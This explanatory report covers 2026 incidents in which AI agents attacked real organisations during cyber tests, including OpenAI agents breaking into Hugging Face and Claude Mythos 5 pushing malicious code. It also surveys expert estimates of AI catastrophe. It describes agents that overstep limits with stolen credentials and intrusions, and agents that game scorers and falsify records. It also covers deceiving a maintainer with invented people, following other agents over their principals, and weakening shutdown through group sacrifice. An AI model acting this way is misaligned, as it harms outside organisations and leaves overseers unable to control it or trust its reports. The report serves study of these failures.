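- 16–17 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI, which was a customer, got in touch to ask whether its own data was affected.
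- 19 July: An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems led the company to investigate. It found evidence the next day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI thinks the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, its incident-response leaders did not realize that the agents were talking to each other, even after the crash in early July. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

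### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone.

The test includes 198 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved. The test's developers did not mean to include impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell whether an attacker could exploit a particular flaw. They estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by the intended route. An agent could pass one of these only if it kept looking and found another way.

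The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%, so an unsolved task was far more likely to come up:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that failure was one reason agents went to the board, though time probably mattered too. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to take part, and an agent with a hard task has more reason to keep working.

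OpenAI had also trained the main model, which it used only for internal research, to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 95% of the attackers ran on this model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Some agents had budgets far larger than those available to customers, enough to run for days.

The agents had also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have received full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have.

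The agents would still have been cheating if they had submitted the flag, because their instructions were to use only the intended flaw. But the mistake shows that an agent's incentives can depend on a false belief about its reward. Anyone who looked only at OpenAI's actual scoring would have seen no reason for the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR had an AI model classify the reasons for joining that 100 of them gave in their written reasoning. These 100 agents joined during the busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July, and most gave more than one reason.

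| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer, or get access to it or its code | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get credentials or shared computing infrastructure | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program that their task told them to attack | 25 |
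| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly seeking the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives also often overlapped, since a record of someone else's attempt might reveal how the scorer worked.

OpenAI emphasizes stolen solutions more in its account, but METR and Redwood said that the agents could already produce the answers and put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that they had earned them (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The difference affects how far such an attack might go, because an agent looking for an answer can stop once it has it, while one trying to learn how it will be judged could find a use for almost any document or password.

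Many of the attackers had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would help. The agent that first ran commands on the servers hoped to find hidden records from earlier agents, although another agent had already searched one set and found nothing useful. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It sent others to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none, though its own run ended soon afterwards.

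By the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, most of these agents intended the break-in as a means of learning about the scorer, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect. They would have had little reason to break in if they had been sure of learning about the scorer anyway.

### How the goal spread

None of the agents initially aimed to attack Hugging Face. On 9 July, the agent that had set up the main message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. A second agent searched for them and found some the next day. Early on 11 July, it also found a way to read private files from a Hugging Face server. A third agent repeated the method and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped what they were working on to join in.

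Goals could also outlast the agent that started with them. The board's founder had an impossible task and a limited budget. About ten hours after it set up the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it its notes so that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

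More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in. So many may have treated a stranger's message as an instruction because OpenAI had trained its models to split up work with other agents through an official tool. The 90% figure isn't an estimate for AI agents in general, because these agents had already found the board and were mostly looking for ways to cheat. The great majority of agents in the test never used the board.

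### Sacrifices for the group

To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed some agents to try things that might ruin their own chance of passing, and several agreed. One never reported back after trying an action that might permanently crash its machine, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

Many volunteers believed they were sacrificing little. They had seen a correct flag obtained by cheating, and believed the scorer would detect this and fail them whatever they did next. One volunteer with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but appears to have gone ahead after a recruiter told it to honour its commitment.

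Others helped when they had nothing to gain, and METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. But one agent that had proposed a kind of experiment cancelled its own turn minutes before it was due to finish, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

These sacrifices complicate the usual argument about self-preservation, because an agent has much less reason to resist shutdown if others share its goal and will carry on. A single agent might then be easier to switch off, but a group could be harder to stop, since its members would accept losses and leave their notes behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model did find material from the July attackers and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory.

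### What the agents knew

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent refused, deciding that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should stay away from them. A few others refused only certain actions. One kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another, which had access to an email account through a hacked system, asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both were using a hacked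 system at the time, so their objection to deceiving a person did not extend to breaking into computers.

METR also searched its records for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead. An easy way to contact staff might have helped the agents that posted on the board, though any that treated the board as their authority might not have used it.

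Many agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer they imagined rather than people.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a security hole that gave it access to the original, copied it exactly and earned a positive reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had unusually wide permissions, used them to take full control of its machine, and changed the time.

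OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access over one training run that contributed to the main model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply. The model had been in training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned there that leaving notes for strangers could help.

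This is good evidence for an incentive in the first of the three senses, that training rewarded the behaviour. It would be stronger if OpenAI had trained a second copy of the model without those rewards and found that the copy behaved better. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the attack came from those rewards and how much from general persistence, the impossible tasks or the influence of other agents.

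After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the software from its coding product, Codex, along with Codex's standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harm. OpenAI's products can also use a second model to check risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

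A 100-fold drop may not reduce the danger from a group by the same amount. Suppose that 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would break into outside systems under the original conditions. A 100-fold drop would leave ten, who could still post what they found for others to use, as the agent with the Hugging Face credentials did. Companies also have to train and test models before release, often with fewer protections so that they can measure what the models can do. OpenAI had turned off its filters for dangerous hacking in this test for that reason.

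### Six days at OpenAI

Much of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. This scope excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that, in some decisions about wording and redaction, it considered the risk that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

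The records seem fairly complete. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and an AI system traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. The investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Interpreting the records was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's contribution to a Hugging Face code repository was malicious and deceptive. The same model had also powered some of the attacking agents, though the investigators saw no sign that it lied to them. The basic events are well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face have their own technical records of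 them, but the counts of the agents' motives depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

Neither investigation found an agent that aimed to hurt people, but METR's agreed questions and twelve systematic searches did not cover whether the agents would have accepted worse harm in other circumstances. If the agents had believed that details of the scorer were on a hospital's computers, those that refused to manipulate a dataset owner or delete servers might have held back. Most of the others, however, had continued after recognising that they were doing something wrong.

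### Did the agents go rogue?

Security specialists have mostly blamed OpenAI. Vishal Misra told Gulf News that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do, and that no security engineer would have let such a lax system run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the attack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue.

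The missed warnings support them. OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents between May and July, and a test with no route to the internet could not have led to this attack. But even if better security had removed the opportunity, the agents would still have had a reason to look for one. They also used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so carelessness explains only part of their success. Misra's point about training is right in that OpenAI had rewarded similar behaviour, though unintentionally.

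OpenAI's main explanation is reward hacking. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, similarly described a problem of misspecified goals and said the model "wasn't malicious". Reward hacking fits the agents' interest in the scorer and the experiments in which models changed their behaviour to suit what they believed a grader wanted.

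Others see the attack as an example of instrumental goals. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom objects to the reassurance that the agents "didn't go rogue" because they were only pursuing the task they had been given. An AI told to make paperclips would also be pursuing its task if it destroyed the world to make them. He refers readers to books by Bostrom, Stuart Russell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for the argument that instrumental goals can be as dangerous as a sinister final goal. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, goes further and sees the attack as a large step towards an AI takeover.

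The two explanations are compatible. The agents were reward hacking when they tried to fool the scorer, and pursuing an instrumental goal when they collected passwords to help them do it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* combines the two explanations. It suggests that training on tasks gives an AI goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to do the kinds of things that worked before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general.

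The agents' mistake about the scorer helps to distinguish planning from habit. An agent that only repeated what had earned reward before would probably have submitted the correct flag as soon as it had one. Many of these agents held back because they wrongly expected the scorer to reject it, and they searched for ways around that problem, which looks like planning towards a goal. The 44 agents that joined partly to see what they could find seem to have acted more out of a habit of exploring.

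There is much less evidence that the agents sought power that would last beyond the test. They were also not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had launched them, although it did not know what they were doing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is the right word if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals of its own.

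OpenAI has accepted that the problem went beyond security. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company said the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), it also called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions that no person directed. Evidence from OpenAI's own training records supports that description, though it also suits a company that wants the whole industry to share the blame.

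### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that he called it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his complaint that accounts of the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok". He blamed a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

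The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The other is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people. Bonta also said that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks.

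Bonta rejects the "rogue AI" story, but the lawsuit does accuse OpenAI of developing dangerous models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and attack third parties, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's case therefore depends partly on the models' tendencies, because an attack is foreseeable only if the company had reason to expect that its agents might try one. The notes from May, the alert in June and the crash in July are all relevant to whether OpenAI had such a reason.

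OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Even if other companies have the same problem, that would not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and it might make the attack look more foreseeable.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Even if the court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation, each defendant would owe only $1.75 million, so the changes and the lost profits would probably matter much more to OpenAI. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

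## Other recorded cases of harmful agent behaviour

OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI company has the same problem. A good deal of evidence supports this, some of it from before the July attack.

### What METR saw inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers four weeks in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR grouped what it learned under means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity covered whether a harmful attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards.

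METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. This reflects the agents' uneven abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs, so an agent like that would have trouble paying for its own computers.

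Agents routinely cheated to pass METR's hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. Another found the answer key and submitted a deliberately imperfect answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal the cheating.

The case most relevant to rogue deployments looks harmless. Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Agents usually work under a limit on computing, so an agent that will break rules to finish its task has a reason to take more computing than it was given.

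METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is some evidence that the agents did not have such goals, because METR could read the models' reasoning, and the leading models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Still, an agent with a lasting hidden goal might have had no occasion to act on it or mention it in those four weeks.

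### Scoring 44 incidents

METR collected cases for the report and has kept adding to them. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Each has a score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and one for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier by how hard the overreach would have been for a person and how hard the deception would have been to discover. Opus 4.7 was also the agent in seven of the incidents.

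Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This offers only limited reassurance, because the catalogue would probably miss a case that left no evidence.

The catalogue is also a poor guide to which company's models behave worst. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests, as the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from OpenAI, a split that mostly reflects how much each company publishes. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

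### The maintainer who refused the code

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack. Their task, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this was necessary.

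In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, where it set up attack tools on the public internet, but they did not work.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target is expected to install. It submitted a change with hidden malicious code to a public software project, then invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent had picked two unconnected developers because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. When another user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a new version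 and claimed to have fixed an accident.

The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. One member of the public opened the code, but suspected what it was and used a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The agent did all this to complete its task. It considered whether its surroundings were real, and at one point wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. As in the July attack on Hugging Face, the task's difficulty probably contributed. A mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task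 properly.

### Telling the model that its target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the maintainer was fictional. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

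The researchers made up to 16 edits stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. In other runs, the researchers asked it about the situation instead of letting it continue, and after about four edits it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

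So the model could reach the right answer but not act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also think it engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

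One objection is that the replay was a simulation, so a model that treated it as one was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study for that reason. But this doesn't explain why Mythos 5 gave one answer when asked and acted on another.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). Anthropic said that the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these" (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026). It also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour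 immediately.

### Intrusions during Anthropic's own tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three outside organisations. In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

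| Model | What it did | Who was affected | What it made of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | The company, whose user data it copied and some of whose records it deleted | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software | 15 outside systems that installed it, and a security company whose database it entered | Called the internet a simulation |
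| An internal research model | Looked for other targets after its own shut down, and broke into outside systems | A company whose online application it compromised | Took the systems for other contestants' targets until it recognised a real company, then stopped |

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

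In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told something false and arguably drew a reasonable conclusion from it. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) changed its mind. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence the model had encountered during the PyPI attack, without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for only about 1% during the attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. The same caution applies to the last column of the table and to the reasons any agent gives.

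A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity seems to have outweighed the earlier reminder. This may partly explain why warnings inside a long summary had so little effect in AISI's experiment.

When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the research model recognised the company, the model repeated its decision to stop within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic then added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. With that instruction, the model always quit within four turns of losing its original target. This suggests that part of its incentive to attack strangers was the lack of an acceptable way to give up.

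In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that agents pursued goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with each other. That assessment did not cover UK AISI's test, in which the same model, Mythos 5, did two of these things. It disguised its malicious code after being challenged, and UK AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions online that later agents discovered and used. The absence of such behaviour in a few incidents is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do in a slightly different one.

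Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports a similar accident at OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a basic flaw in a real website during another test involving Irregular. OpenAI had told the model to find hidden information in a simulated environment that was meant to have no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. According to OpenAI, the model mistook the website for part of the simulation. The Indian Express notes that Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents.

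The same partner built the tests in which all four Anthropic incidents happened and was also involved in the OpenAI website case, so these cases are less independent than they look. They are good evidence that models from two companies will attack real systems when a test is misconfigured in this way, but much weaker evidence about how models behave in other kinds of work.

### Are newer models better?

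It depends on the company and on what the test measures.

| Measure | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in a test on live systems | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Lying about having finished an impossible programming task | Two earlier OpenAI models: 10%, then 7% | GPT-5.5: 29% |
| Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.8: 8%; Mythos 5: 60% | Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
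| Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% |

The figures on destructive actions come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. The figures on lying come from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, as quoted by 80,000 Hours. For the last two rows, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the agent could attack an outsider unconnected to its task.

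Mythos Preview's low score did not predict Mythos 5's behaviour a few months later. Anthropic said its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The zero attack rates also need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5's reasoning was more reassuring, since it mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs, so they may have held back partly for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so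 it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet.

Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether Claude improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some direct evidence for training. When it added more exercises in good conduct to a model's reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a separate test. AISI says it can't confidently credit alignment for the lower attack rates when awareness of being tested has risen so much. Both may have contributed, but harmful behaviour persists. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

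### Counting incidents

To turn a number of incidents into a rate, one has to divide by the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. The published figures give wildly different answers:

AISI's test of Mythos 5: 9 / 43 runs ≈ 21%
Anthropic's first search: 6 / 141,006 runs ≈ 1 in 23,500
Anthropic's wider search: 7 / 481 million transcripts ≈ 1 in 69 million

AISI's figure comes from one hard task with internet access, and the runs weren't fully independent because some agents found what others had left behind. Anthropic's wider search covered huge numbers of records unrelated to hacking, and only 9.2 million of them showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. None of the three figures is the rate for an agent doing a company's accounts. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but that count can't be turned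 into a rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran.

Reports can also rise because people are looking harder. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began its search two days later and had found three incidents by the following day, the earliest from April. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. iTnews reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 of its own old records. Disclosures would therefore surge in the summer of 2026 even if agents had been misbehaving at a steady rate all year.

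Companies also decide what to disclose. In its May report, METR said that each of the four companies could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, and could have that information removed or anonymized. The companies had no power to approve the report itself. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions. METR warns in its catalogue that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

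Most of the serious intrusions happened with safeguards off, which is a reason for less concern. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three intrusions it studied closely. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI also had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. However, many of the milder cases in METR's catalogue come from real use, and the agents in those cases had much the same motive as in the serious intrusions, which was to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it.

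METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what these researchers would need, including the ability to run the models themselves and search their training data. They could then test whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account of the July attack.

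## Expert estimates and the charge of speculation

Better investigations could show why agents misbehaved in 2026, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody can calculate that from incident counts, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. Their estimates range from practically zero to near certainty, and critics call the whole subject speculation.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

The most frequently quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 responded. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer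 was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad.

The concern is older than ChatGPT. Grace's first survey, in 2016, also had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% from a 2019 survey.

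Small changes in wording affect the answers. Grace's team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for disaster from AI advances in general, but 10% for disaster from people's inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster. People like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%, which may explain part of the gap.

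A much larger effect appeared in another study, which Grace discusses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that someone who meant one in millions would have typed 0 or 1 in her survey, not 5, and that nobody seems to have reproduced the effect. She also found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Her reply is convincing that people who typed 5 did not mean one in millions, but less convincing as evidence that most respondents had a settled probability in mind before she asked.

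### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers Grace contacted took part, and worried people might have been more willing to reply. Her team tried to prevent this by offering payment and by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The best check is the group of respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable AI. Their median estimate was also 5%, which makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the result.

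Selection matters far more in other groups. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a similar question before the event began, and its median was between 40% and 60%. The wording and date differed from Grace's, but the audience was also not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

Expertise is hard to define here. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know least are the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worry may equally lead people to learn the arguments, and a single survey can't separate the two.

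### Forecasters and their record

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get the two sides to try to persuade each other. The 169 participants included specialists in particular threats and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in predicting world events. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the specialists put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

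The participants in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for confirmation of their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed for being wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

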